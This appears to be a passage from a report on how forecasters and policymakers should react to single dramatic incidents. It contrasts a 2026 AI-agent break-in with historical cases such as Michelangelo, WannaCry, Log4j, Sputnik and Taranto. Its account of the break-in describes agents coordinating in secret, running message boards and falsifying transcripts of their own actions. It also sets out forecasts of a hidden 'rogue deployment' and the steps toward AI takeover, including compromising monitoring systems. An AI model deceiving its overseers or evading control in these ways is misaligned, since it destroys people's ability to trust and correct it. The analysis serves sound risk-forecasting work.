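So a doubter would update too little on what AI can do now and slightly too much on how fast it is improving. The second error is small because the calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. Participants in the card experiment could see how the decks differed, but after a real incident people have to judge the ratio themselves. Someone who mistakes a dramatic event for an informative one might use 10, which would raise their forecast of faster progress from 30% to 81%. Misjudging the ratio is therefore the main risk for forecasts of speed.

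### How a reaction fades

*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014) compares flood insurance purchases across American communities in the years before and after large regional floods. In the year after a flood, the number of policies in a flooded community rose by about 9%. It then fell steadily and returned to its old level after roughly nine years.

Flood insurance purchases also rose in communities that had not flooded but were in the same television market as one that had. The increase was about a third as large as in the flooded communities. Television coverage probably explains much of it. The increase was not necessarily a mistake, since residents may still learn something about their own risk from a flood in the next county.

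A rise and then a decline in purchases does not prove that people are irrational either. The forecaster with little evidence in the gamma–Poisson example was right to update in the same way. But a homeowner who knew the full record of local floods would have changed their estimate of the risk little in either direction. Gallagher found that the purchases fitted a model in which people learn by Bayes' rule but forget old floods or never knew about them. The nuclear model also gives older accidents less weight, but people forget floods even where the danger has not changed.

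Insurance purchases are an imperfect measure of belief, since people can buy a policy because a flood reminded them to, without changing their estimate of the risk. Similarly, an AI company that tightens its security after a break-in and relaxes it a year later may never have changed its forecast. Writing down why an estimate is falling is a useful check for forecasters. A good reason would be evidence such as a million closely monitored runs without another case, rather than the fact that people have stopped talking about the incident.

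### What surprised Ajeya Cotra

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, has given an unusually specific account of being surprised. Cotra listed five things that were wrong in the picture of the incident they had started with:

- Scale: Cotra had expected a few agents that escaped separately, or one agent with several helpers. The real number was about 1,200, working in large teams.
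- Messaging: press reports about agents leaving notes had sounded like a garbled description of something ordinary, such as the summaries an agent writes for its own later use. The investigators found several working message boards.
- Goals: Cotra had thought the agents wanted an answer key, not information about the scorer.
- Altruism: some agents risked failing their own task, or ended their run early, so that the group could learn something.
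- Records: agents tried hard to falsify the transcripts of their own actions.

The first two of these surprises are about coordination, which is partly a propensity, since nobody asked the agents to cooperate, and partly a capability, since they managed it. The last three are mainly about propensity, and none is about skill at hacking. Analysts quoted in Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) also reacted to the agents' coordination, which they thought significantly raised the risk of AI escaping human control.

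Cotra's surprise also depended on when the investigation began. That was about a week before OpenAI's talk on 5 August, when little was public beyond OpenAI's first statement. Part of the revision therefore corrected an incomplete early account, and someone who first read about the incident in September would have had less to correct.

To Cotra, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, which typically involved a single agent editing a test or reading a forbidden file. Based on this, Cotra expects that within another six months, or by about the end of February 2027, the best agents will probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment" inside an AI company, meaning a hidden group of agents that keeps running there without the company's knowledge.

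Cotra's six-month date applies only to the ability to take the first step towards takeover, though some readers took it as a prediction of takeover itself. On 30 August Cotra added an explanation of the steps between the two. The hidden agents would have to recruit newer models and compromise the systems meant to catch them. The company would have to hand over more and more of its work, and governments and armies would have to come to depend on its models.

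Cotra's forecast is about capability, although the surprises behind it were mostly about propensity. Cotra already expected capabilities to advance extremely fast, and "continue[s] to expect" this. After the incident, Cotra also thought that one more jump in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could make agents try hard to stay hidden. A reader who expects slower progress in capabilities could accept everything Cotra learned about these agents and still reject the forecast's date.

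The evidence for another such jump is also thin. It comes from comparing typical cheating in early 2026 with the most extreme published case, and extreme cases tend to be followed by milder ones. In Griffin and Tversky's terms, Wijk and colleagues had a lot of evidence about what these agents did, but only one campaign from which to predict what later agents will do.

The forecast is hard to check because, as Cotra worries, a later group might hide its tracks better. If nobody reports a rogue deployment by March, agents may have been unable to set one up, not tried, or done it without being caught. A controlled exercise in which agents try to stay hidden from a company's real monitoring would be a better test. Cotra also gave no pre-investigation probability for the same claim, so nobody can calculate the size of the revision.

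### How far forecasts moved in 2026

Measuring how much people revised their forecasts requires asking the same people the same question before and after the event. Few such before-and-after forecasts exist for the Hugging Face break-in.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). It looks like the best source for comparing forecasts before and after the incident, but its spring and summer surveys closed too early to provide more than a baseline. The survey behind *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which put the chance of a major AI-driven harm by 2050 at 62%, closed on 10 June. The next, reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, closed on 7 July, the day OpenAI launched the agents.

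LEAP does show how much its panel's answers change in ordinary times. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. A shift of 0.2 in the experts' average after the July break-in would therefore be no larger than the change already seen without it.

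Two reported forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people post forecasts, allow a rough comparison. *Situational Awareness* (2026) gives its users' February forecast as a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) by 2033. On 4 September, after the main reports on the incident had come out, a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August update put the median at February 2033. If both figures come from the same question, the median moved by less than about a year over seven months, but the earlier figure is too rounded to show in which direction.

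Metaculus users have also made forecasts about the incident itself. In Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* (2026), 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance of confirmation that the agents took any of OpenAI's model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Nobody could have answered this question before July, and it is more about what happened than about what AI can do.

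The AI Futures Project's April forecast put Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automation of programming at mid 2028, and its August update moved the group's dates slightly earlier. But according to a reader's comparison, Kokotajlo's probability that AI will match top human experts at virtually all mental tasks by the end of 2027 fell from 25% to 23%. Another reader reasonably replied that such a difference means very little.

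| Forecast | Before | After | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP: AI event killing 50 people or costing $100 billion by 2050 | 62% (May–June) | None | None |
| Metaculus: median date of AGI | 2033 (February) | February 2033 (4 September) | Less than about a year |
| Kokotajlo: automation of programming | Mid 2028 (April) | Slightly earlier (16 August) | Small |
| Kokotajlo: AI matches top experts by the end of 2027 | 25% | 23% (16 August) | −2 points |
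| Sentinel: cyberattack costing over $15 billion by 20 April 2027 | 14% (April) | None | None |

The last row comes from Sempere (2026), who reports that forecasters at Sentinel, a group that monitors global risks, gave a range of 5% to 25% after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The answer to the forecast question depends on attackers' choices and companies' defences as well as AI capability, so even a later figure would only partly reflect what people think AI can do.

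None of the changes in the table can be credited to the break-in. The AI Futures Project changed its method between April and August, adding AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. It also made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo described only one personal adjustment to the date, which he moved a month earlier after comparing recent progress with *AI 2027*, the group's scenario from 2025. A new evaluation led Eli Lifland to raise an estimate of how fast AI's research judgement is improving. The August update also came out ten days before the reports that revealed most of what had surprised Cotra.

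The simplest version of the group's new method shows why an incident had so little effect. Let u be the speed-up that AI gives programmers, so that u − 1 is zero when AI gives no help. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, that u − 1 was doubling every five months, and that companies would no longer need human programmers when u reached 20. The time left is then

5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 21 months

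which from August 2026 leads to May 2028. A doubling time of four months would bring the date forward by about four months, and a present speed-up of 2.5 would bring it forward by three. A break-in can change the answer only if it changes one of these inputs, and it is poor evidence about any of them. A method like this protects a forecaster from overreacting to vivid news. It could also make them miss an event that shows the method has left something out.

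Other news would complicate the comparison even if everyone had kept the same method. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), a podcast episode recorded on 3 July, already covers seven big pieces of evidence from that year. On 12 June the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, which could affect any later forecast of government restrictions. FutureSearch (2026) found that every prominent forecaster it tracked who changed their AGI date between January and April moved it earlier, although most had moved theirs later during 2025. Someone who moved their date earlier again in August may have been continuing that trend.

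The public record therefore shows only small changes in forecasts, and it is not enough to determine whether forecasters overreacted or underreacted to the break-in. A forecasting group could have found out with little effort by asking its members the same questions again in the week after OpenAI's admission.

### Small steps and large ones

Research on forecasting tournaments seems to favour small revisions. In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues analysed over 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament. The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts, while less accurate ones tended either to reaffirm their first answer or to make rare, large changes.

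The study found that forecasters who made small revisions did better because their first forecasts were closer to the truth and needed less correction. This does not show that making smaller revisions improves accuracy, and someone whose first forecast is far off gains nothing by making equally small revisions. News about elections and treaties also usually arrives gradually, so large revisions on such questions are often a sign of inattention or panic.

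Bayes' rule limits how much forecasters should move in total, but not how large any single step should be. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, use the following result. If a forecaster starts at probability p and keeps updating correctly until the answer is known,

expected sum of squared revisions = p × (1 − p)

If a forecast starts at 30% and is followed until the question resolves, the squares of its changes should add up to 0.21 on average. A forecaster who starts many questions at 30% is moving too much if their average total is well above 0.21, and too little if it is well below. But 525 steps of two percentage points each and a single leap of 46 points give roughly the same total, and which is right depends on how the evidence arrives.

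When strong evidence arrives all at once, updating in small steps makes forecasts less accurate. If an incident should move a forecaster from 30% to 90%, but they move only five points a month, they will take a year to get there. The tournament scored forecasts by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores were better. If 90% is the correct probability, reporting it gives an expected score of 0.09, while reporting 35%, the forecast after the first step, gives 0.39.

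LEAP's spring survey includes a case where a large revision was justified. On 20 April 2026, the longest task that a model could complete with 80% success on METR's tests took humans 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

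Someone who kept the seven-month doubling time should then have expected about 6.7 hours by December, roughly twice their original forecast. Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, so a forecaster who expected later models to fall back towards the trend could have chosen a lower number. But staying near 3.4 hours would have meant expecting almost no progress for the rest of the year, and a cautious revision to 3.7 would also have been too small.

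*Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk* checked forecasts on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall and much more accurate than the public, but both groups underestimated AI progress. A forecaster who keeps erring in the same direction has probably revised too little each time.

A large revision to a forecast requires evidence that was unlikely on the forecaster's old view and much more likely on some plausible alternative. Surprise alone is not enough, since a badly reported event is surprising too. The break-in meets this condition for forecasts about whether hundreds of agents would organise themselves without being asked, a possibility few forecasters had considered. It does not meet the condition for forecasts about whether AI could hack a company, at least among people who knew the tests that had led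 Epoch AI to expect that it could.

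## Past reactions to single events in cybersecurity and other technologies

It is too early to say whether people reacted too strongly or too weakly to the Hugging Face break-in. Older events are easier to judge because we know what happened next. Each of the five cases here began with a striking event, and we have records of what else people could have known at the time.

### The Michelangelo virus

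Michelangelo was a virus that spread between personal computers on floppy disks. If someone started an infected computer on 6 March, the artist's birthday, the virus overwrote parts of the hard disk. It first turned up in New Zealand in early 1991 and became famous in January 1992, when news agencies reported that the manufacturer Leading Edge had shipped up to 500 infected computers.

Rosenberger (1992), in *Michelangelo fiasco*, traces forecasts about the Michelangelo virus day by day. On 29 January, a news agency wrote that the virus could erase data on hundreds of thousands of computers. By 11 February, John McAfee, whose company sold antivirus software, had estimated five million. On 3 March, a German computer scientist estimated that the virus was on a quarter of all American PCs.

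According to Smith in *The Little Virus That Didn't*, McAfee had extrapolated from a study in which 15% of the computers at 600 sites were infected. McAfee later claimed to have told reporters "50,000 to 5 million, take your pick". In January McAfee had also said that Michelangelo accounted for 14% of infection reports. Because that figure is a share of reported infections, it doesn't show how many computers had no virus.

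Much better data existed at IBM, where researchers had spent years recording virus incidents as they happened in a large, stable group of PCs, mostly at big companies. Kephart and White, in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, report that two other viruses, Stoned and Jerusalem, caused 34% of the incidents in 1991. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, recall that Michelangelo was not among the most common viruses in their data. They had estimated that ordinary hardware failures would destroy about as many hard disks on 6 March as the virus would. These companies used antivirus software, so homes and universities may have been worse off, but probably not by enough to make up the difference.

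On the day, AT&T lost data on two of its roughly 250,000 PCs. Another antivirus company had predicted that 500,000 of the more than 35 million computers in the United States would be infected. At that rate, AT&T would have had about 3,600 infected machines. Reporters who looked for victims worldwide found a few thousand, including 2,400 from a mistaken report about one college in New Jersey. McAfee's own estimate afterwards was 10,000, based on a count of calls from victims and a guess that one victim in 20 had called.

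McAfee said that damage was low partly because so many people had taken precautions. This is plausible, since shops sold out of antivirus software and a huge number of people checked their computers in the final two weeks. But if millions of computers had been infected, those people would have found Michelangelo in enormous numbers before removing it. White and colleagues report that people instead found Stoned about three times as often. If that ratio held everywhere, five million Michelangelo infections would have implied about 15 million of Stoned. The warnings probably saved some people's data, but there weren't millions of infections to remove.

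The reaction was too large, and people could have known this beforehand. Charles Rutstein, a researcher at a security consulting group, says he told reporters early on to expect at most 10,000 infected computers, 1/500 of McAfee's highest figure. Yet he wrote on 6 March that the hype was justified if it saved one critical machine at a hospital. He could consistently hold both positions, because a warning can be worth giving even if its numbers are badly wrong. But wrong numbers also lead people to distrust later ones. Virus Bulletin's *The Real Virus Problem* (1993) says that many antivirus companies had record sales before 6 March, and that the public had distrusted the industry's figures ever since.

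### WannaCry and NotPetya

On 12 May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry spread by itself between Windows computers, using a flaw Microsoft had fixed in March. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). England's National Health Service (NHS) was badly hit, although the attackers had not singled it out. Tripwire's *WannaCry Affected 34% of NHS Trusts in England, Investigation Finds* reports disruption at 81 of 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and infections at 595 family doctors' practices. On the evening of 12 May, a security researcher stopped the attack by activating a "kill switch" in WannaCry.

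The NHS had several warnings before WannaCry. In 2014 the government told trusts they needed robust plans to stop using old software such as Windows XP. In March and April 2017 the NHS's technology body sent out critical alerts about the flaw that WannaCry exploited, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NHS and Government to Blame for WannaCry, Says NAO*. The health department had also received a warning about cyberattacks a year before the attack, but the National Audit Office found that it did not send a formal written reply until July 2017, two months after the attack.

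These were warnings about something that might happen until 12 May, when the attack showed everyone that this one flaw could let an attack spread around the world in a day. The right forecast was that somebody would probably use the flaw again soon, because the attack code was already public and a new attacker only had to leave out the kill switch.

NotPetya followed on 27 June, six and a half weeks later. It entered companies through a doctored update to Ukrainian accounting software and spread inside their networks, partly through the same Windows flaw, which Microsoft had patched over three months earlier. It looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data, and it cost several multinational companies hundreds of millions of dollars each.

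Any organisation that still had the flaw in June had reacted too little to WannaCry. The kill switch may have made this mistake easier to make, because it ended the emergency without fixing the flaw on any computer.

It is less clear how many organisations ignored WannaCry, because some of NotPetya's victims may have responded to it. NotPetya could also steal passwords from one unpatched computer and use them to log in to patched ones, so a company that had patched 99% of its computers could still have suffered badly. Some equipment is also hard to update, for instance because a hospital can't switch it off or its maker no longer supports it.

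### The Log4j flaw

Log4j is free software that programmers build into other programs to record what those programs do. In December 2021 the public learned that it had a serious flaw. An attacker could send a program a specially written line of text, for example in place of the name of their web browser. When Log4j recorded the text, it treated part of it as an instruction to fetch code from the attacker's computer, and the program then ran that code.

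In the first few days, the available evidence was mostly about how easy the Log4j flaw was to exploit and how widely Log4j was used. The US government's vulnerability database rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10. Google estimated that the flaw affected about 17,000 software packages, or 4% of the main public collection for the Java programming language. Neither figure shows how many attacks would succeed.

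Officials and security companies reacted strongly to the Log4j flaw. Jen Easterly, then head of the US cybersecurity agency, called it "one of the most serious I've seen in my entire career". The agency gave civilian departments two weeks to deal with it. One department spent 33,000 hours on the work, according to *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first report by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel set up to study major cyber incidents.

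Five days after the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to use the flaw. But attempts are a poor measure of danger, as *The Race to the Vulnerable* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2022) shows. Its data come from four blocks of unused internet addresses in Europe and the United States, where nobody has an ordinary reason to send traffic. On 19 and 20 December the American block received over 40,000 attempts a day, 80% of them from a single address in Russia. By January the daily number had dropped to 2,000 or less. Some of the early traffic also came from security researchers looking for vulnerable systems.

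In July 2022 the Board reported that attackers had used the flaw less than many experts had predicted. It knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j. But it said this conclusion was hard to reach, because no authoritative source tracks such attacks and many organisations do not record them. Verdict reports that an executive at one security company found the conclusion hard to accept, given how widely organisations use Log4j. The objection has some force, since an intruder who got in quietly in December 2021 might still have been undetected in July.

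The Board also predicted that vulnerable copies of Log4j would remain in use for a decade or longer. Evidence so far supports this forecast. In *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope*, Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026) monitored 209 unused IP addresses in India and were still recording attempts to exploit the flaw in October 2025. The attempts increasingly came from a small set of repeat sources and were better disguised than before.

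### Did the alarm prevent the harm?

A warning can lead people to prevent the disaster it predicts. The forecast then looks wrong even if it was right about what would have happened otherwise.

In *Log4Shell*, an article for the security company Sophos, Wisniewski argues that the Log4j flaw was so severe that the largest cloud services and software makers repaired it at once, which averted a wave of attacks. He compares this to the year 2000 bug. The Record's *Most attackers lose interest in Log4Shell* (2022) puts more weight on another explanation, which Wisniewski also considers possible. Programs use Log4j in many different ways, so the simple attack that caused the alarm did not work on all of them. Attackers had to study each program separately, and most did not bother.

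One can write the harm as

systems broken into = exposed systems × share left unrepaired × chance that an unrepaired system is broken into

The alarm lowers the second term. If the forecast was too high, the error is probably in the third term. The next table uses invented numbers to show that the two explanations can lead to the same total.

| | Exposed systems | Left unrepaired | Chance of a break-in if unrepaired | Systems broken into |
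|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast if nobody acts | 1,000,000 | 100% | 50% | 500,000 |
| The alarm prevented the harm | 1,000,000 | 5% | 50% | 25,000 |
| The forecast was too high | 1,000,000 | 50% | 5% | 25,000 |

The best evidence of whether the original forecast was right is therefore what happened to the systems that nobody repaired, not the total harm. If attackers broke into half of them, the forecast was about right and the repairs prevented most of the harm. If they broke into one in 20, the danger was smaller than people thought.

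To collect this evidence, researchers could set up deliberately vulnerable decoys and count how many get taken over. They could compare organisations that made repairs in the first week with similar ones that took two months. They could also check, for each program, whether most repairs came before or after attackers had working code to exploit it. The unused addresses that Hiesgen and colleagues watched can't provide this evidence, because no vulnerable software was running there.

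The evidence partly supports both explanations. Wisniewski reports that by early January only a handful of the customers Sophos monitors had faced an attempted intrusion through Log4j. Yet the number of vulnerable files on computers Sophos protects had not fallen, which suggests that repairs were not the only reason for the low number of attacks. The file count isn't a clean test, though, because many of those files were probably on internal machines that outsiders could not reach directly.

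Many copies of VMware Horizon, a program that lets employees use their work computers remotely, were open to the internet. Each had to be updated by hand, and one method of attack worked on all of them. Attackers exploited Horizon on a large scale, with a wave of attacks starting on 19 January, almost six weeks after the flaw was disclosed. So the flaw could be as dangerous as people feared when attackers had a ready-made method and owners had not fixed their copies. But relatively few programs seem to have been this easy to attack.

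Most likely, the forecast of rapid, widespread exploitation was too high and the repairs also prevented a good deal of harm. Nobody has the data to determine how much each contributed to the limited damage. Even if the forecast was too high, 33,000 hours may have been a reasonable amount of work to remove a flaw that attackers were still trying to use four years later.

Anyone who claims that a warning worked should be able to say what would have shown that it didn't. Otherwise, any outcome could be counted as evidence that it worked. Forecasters can address this by publishing two forecasts in advance, one of the harm if nobody acts and one of the harm if people respond as expected. The first can be checked against what happens to those who did not act, and the second against the total harm.

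This problem mainly affects forecasts of harm. A company that patches its software after hearing about AI hacking makes a break-in less likely but does not make the AI less skilled. Capability forecasts are therefore easier to score, if someone tests the capability directly.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on the same type of rocket. This showed that Soviet engineers could build a rocket powerful enough to reach America, but not how many they would build.

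American intelligence agencies had to estimate that number with little information. According to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a declassified history by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the agencies judged in December 1957 that the Soviet programme had extremely high priority and might be a "crash" programme. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass-producing ICBMs, and in a paper that June the CIA accepted the claim as fact.

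The best systematic evidence on the Soviet missile programme was a count of test flights, which suggested slower progress than expected. A panel of American missile experts knew of 10 tests by November 1958 and expected another 20 to 30 by July 1959. When the panel met in August 1959, there had been only 15 more. The experts concluded that the Soviet Union was working at a "deliberate" pace and would have only about 10 missiles in the short term, but they still thought it could have 400 to 500 by late 1962.

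Analysts also looked for launch sites. In early 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected locations and could confirm only one, the test range. CIA analysts calculated that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, which would have been very hard to hide. Some people attributed the lack of sites to incomplete photography, since American spy planes had covered only part of the country, but this did not explain why other signs were missing too.

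The main estimate, approved in February 1960, still projected a large, fast-growing force. The next table compares this projection with the numbers analysts later established.

| Date | Actual Soviet ICBM launchers | Main estimate | US Air Force's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid 1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid 1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid 1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

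The main estimate of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Politicians spoke of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and one defense secretary testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor denied that there was a gap, explaining that the agencies now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to do instead of what it could do. In this report's terms, they had moved from capability towards propensity. The change made sense, but senators suspected that the agencies had made it to get a smaller number.

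On 1 May 1960, during the search for the missing missiles, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane that was on its way to photograph suspected launch sites. The United States then ended its flights over the country.

Better evidence arrived within months. In August 1960 a satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, called the missile gap a hoax. By that summer, satellite photographs were good enough to identify launch sites and rule out many suspected ones.

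In June 1961 the agencies still disagreed. The main estimate was 50 to 100 Soviet ICBM launchers, the Air Force said at least 120, and the Army and Navy said "a few". In a September memo published by the U.S. State Department, intelligence officials conceded that 50 to 100 was probably too high. Later that month the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate to 10 to 25. It explained that the first Soviet ICBM was probably too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, so Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller model.

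The new estimate also projected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The CIA claimed good coverage of only a little more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, but even this incomplete search was far more useful than an inference from one impressive rocket.

The reaction was too large, especially later on. In December 1957 it was reasonable to think that several hundred missiles were possible within a few years. By early 1960 the low number of tests and the absence of launch sites should have made forecasters much less sure. Their range for mid-1961 started at 140, but a range starting at about 10 would have fit the evidence better. They were right about shorter-range missiles, for which the Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers, most of them within range of Europe.

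### Taranto and Pearl Harbor

On the night of 11 November 1940, British biplanes from the aircraft carrier HMS Illustrious attacked the Italian fleet in Taranto harbour and disabled three battleships, according to EBSCO's *Battle of Taranto*. Many naval officers had thought that ships in a shallow harbour were safe from torpedoes dropped by aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Raid at Taranto* explains that a torpedo dives when it hits the water and was usually thought to need a depth of at least 75 feet to level out.

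On 22 November the US Navy's chief, Admiral Harold Stark, wrote that the attack on Taranto had increased his concern for the fleet at Pearl Harbor, according to *Pearl Harbor Attack*, the report of a later congressional investigation. The Navy also had an observer, John Opie, aboard the Illustrious. Opie asked to visit Pearl Harbor to pass on what he had learned, but The National Interest's *The (Almost) Forgotten Tale* says his request was ignored.

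The decision that mattered was whether to protect the ships with anti-torpedo nets. On 15 February 1941, Stark's office wrote to the Pacific Fleet that aircraft needed at least 75 feet of water to drop torpedoes successfully, and that the British had dropped theirs at Taranto in 84 to 90 feet (*Exhibit No. 17 (Hart Inquiry)*, 1941). Pearl Harbor was only 45 feet deep. The letter concluded that this limited the need for nets, which were also expensive, heavy and slow to lay, and would obstruct ships in a crowded harbour. The local commanders agreed that they did not want the nets then available.

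If the Navy's figures are right, Taranto and Pearl Harbor differed enough in depth to give the commanders at Pearl Harbor a real reason to think that Taranto did not apply to them. They had no reason, though, to think that 75 feet was a permanent limit. Taranto is still often described as proof that Pearl Harbor was vulnerable, and Correll (2017), for example, calls the two harbours about equally deep.

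There was already evidence against it. In July 1940, British aircraft torpedoed the French battleship Richelieu at Dakar, in West Africa, where the charted depth was only 42 feet. The February letter mentions that the water at Dakar was very shallow and that the French had since put double nets around the Richelieu, but not why they might have done so.

*Exhibit No. 19 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941), a Navy letter dated 13 June 1941, withdrew the 75-foot rule. Recent American and British torpedoes had made much shallower dives, so no depth of water could be assumed to be safe. The letter also corrected the account of Taranto, where several torpedoes might have been dropped in 66 to 72 feet of water. But it added that an attack in 60 feet or more was "much more likely", which may have reassured those responsible for Pearl Harbor, which was 45 feet deep and still had no torpedo nets in December.

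The Japanese navy drew the opposite conclusion from Taranto. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto was already considering an attack on Pearl Harbor, and according to Correll, the British success confirmed that it was feasible. Japanese planners then worked on adapting their torpedoes to shallow water. On 7 December 1941, their aircraft torpedoed several American battleships at Pearl Harbor.

The American reaction was too small, even though senior officers took the general danger seriously, because they treated a limit on existing torpedoes as a fact about the harbour. They then failed to reconsider torpedo nets properly after the Navy withdrew that limit.

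### Comparing the five cases

The cases suggest a difference between the two kinds of error, although Log4j fits it less neatly than the others.

| Event | What it showed | What people wrongly concluded | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michelangelo | Some new computers carried a destructive virus | Millions of computers had it | Too large |
| Sputnik | The Soviet Union could build a rocket that reached America | It would soon have hundreds | Too large |
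| Log4j | A line of text could take over some systems | Attackers would quickly do this almost everywhere | Forecast probably too large |
| WannaCry | One Windows flaw could carry an attack around the world | Repairs could wait | Too small in many organisations |
| Taranto | Aircraft could torpedo battleships in a defended harbour | Shallow water still protected Pearl Harbor | Too small |

People who over-reacted estimated a rate or a quantity from a single real event, though the event contained hardly any information about that number. The Fukushima study at least divided the number of meltdowns by half a century of reactor operation. McAfee had no comparable figure for ordinary computers, and the missile analysts had no reliable count of launch sites.

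People who under-reacted explained away proof that such an attack was possible. They found a condition that had applied to the event but not to them, or something that had ended it, and treated that as lasting protection. The condition was often real, but they should have asked how hard it would be for an attacker to get around it. In WannaCry's case this meant leaving a few lines out of a program, and in Taranto's it meant redesigning part of a torpedo, which took some months.

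The same question helps with the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards, the agents had huge computing budgets, and nobody interrupted them for a weekend. But an attacker who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards fairly easily, the cost of a given amount of AI work keeps falling, and whether an attack goes uninterrupted for a weekend depends on the victim. So although these conditions are a good reason not to expect such break-ins every week, they give little reason to think that they will remain rare.

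A person can also over-react and under-react to the same event. They might conclude that AI agents are now breaking into companies everywhere, which the break-in does not show, while still doubting that agents can find zero-days, even though the break-in shows they can. Whether people over-reacted therefore depends on which forecast is meant.

These five cases, three over-reactions and two under-reactions, can't show which error is more common. They are famous because something went visibly wrong, either a disaster that people failed to prevent or a panic over very little. Few people remember the cases where the reaction was about right, such as the many warnings that everyone sensibly ignored or the flaws that companies repaired before anyone exploited them.

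To find out, researchers would need a list of events chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. They could take every software flaw that received the maximum severity score in a given year, record what experts predicted in the first week, and check two years later how many attacks had succeeded. This would still cover only one field, and researchers would face the same lack of data that the Cyber Safety Review Board faced.

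Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was once we know the outcome, also affects the verdicts. The June 1941 letter about torpedoes was one of many at the time and went to naval districts all over the country, though it now looks like an obvious warning. Stark's letter after Taranto mentioned possible activities by Japanese residents of Hawaii before it mentioned an attack from overseas. The Navy's historians also dispute the popular picture of a fleet caught relaxing. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 066* describes crews exhausted by months of exercises for a war that their commanders knew was coming. According to the U.S. Navy, the battleships were in port largely because they would have been vulnerable at sea without aircraft carriers to protect them.

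A bad outcome doesn't prove that a forecast was bad. If a Navy planner had given a torpedo attack on Pearl Harbor a 10% chance, the attack would not show that the estimate was wrong, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. The attack would be much stronger evidence against an estimate of 0.1%.

Relying on documents written before the outcome is the best protection against hindsight. By that standard, the case against the Michelangelo forecasts is the strongest of the five, because IBM's data already existed. The case against the 1960 missile estimates is also good, since the experts had written down how many tests they expected and could see that the real number was lower. The verdict on Taranto rests mainly on the Dakar attack and the June letter. The case is weakest for WannaCry, because there is no count of the organisations that repaired the flaw between May and June 2017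 or of the reasons the others did not.

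## How far policy should follow a single incident

Revising a forecast and changing a policy are separate steps. A forecaster should update on any relevant evidence, however weak. A government or company has to choose among a few actions, each with drawbacks, so its best choice may stay the same after a large update or change after a small one.

### The threshold rule

The simplest rule is to act when the expected loss avoided is greater than the cost:

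p × L > C

Acting is worth the cost when pL > C, where p is the probability of the harm if nobody acts, L is the loss that acting would avoid if the harm were coming, and C is the cost of acting. The threshold probability is therefore C/L. If acting costs 50 and would avoid a loss of 1,000, the threshold is 5%.

| Probability of harm | Expected loss avoided | Cost of acting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
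| 4% | 40 | 50 | Wait |
| 6% | 60 | 50 | Act |
| 30% | 300 | 50 | Act |
| 60% | 600 | 50 | Act |

An incident that moves the probability from 4% to 6% changes the decision. Anyone who was at 30% should have acted already, because waiting meant losing 250 on average, so a rise to 60% does not change what they should do.

The larger move can still justify doing more. If a second measure costs 400 and would avoid a further loss of 1,000, it is worth taking once the probability exceeds 40%, and the move from 30% to 60% crosses that threshold.

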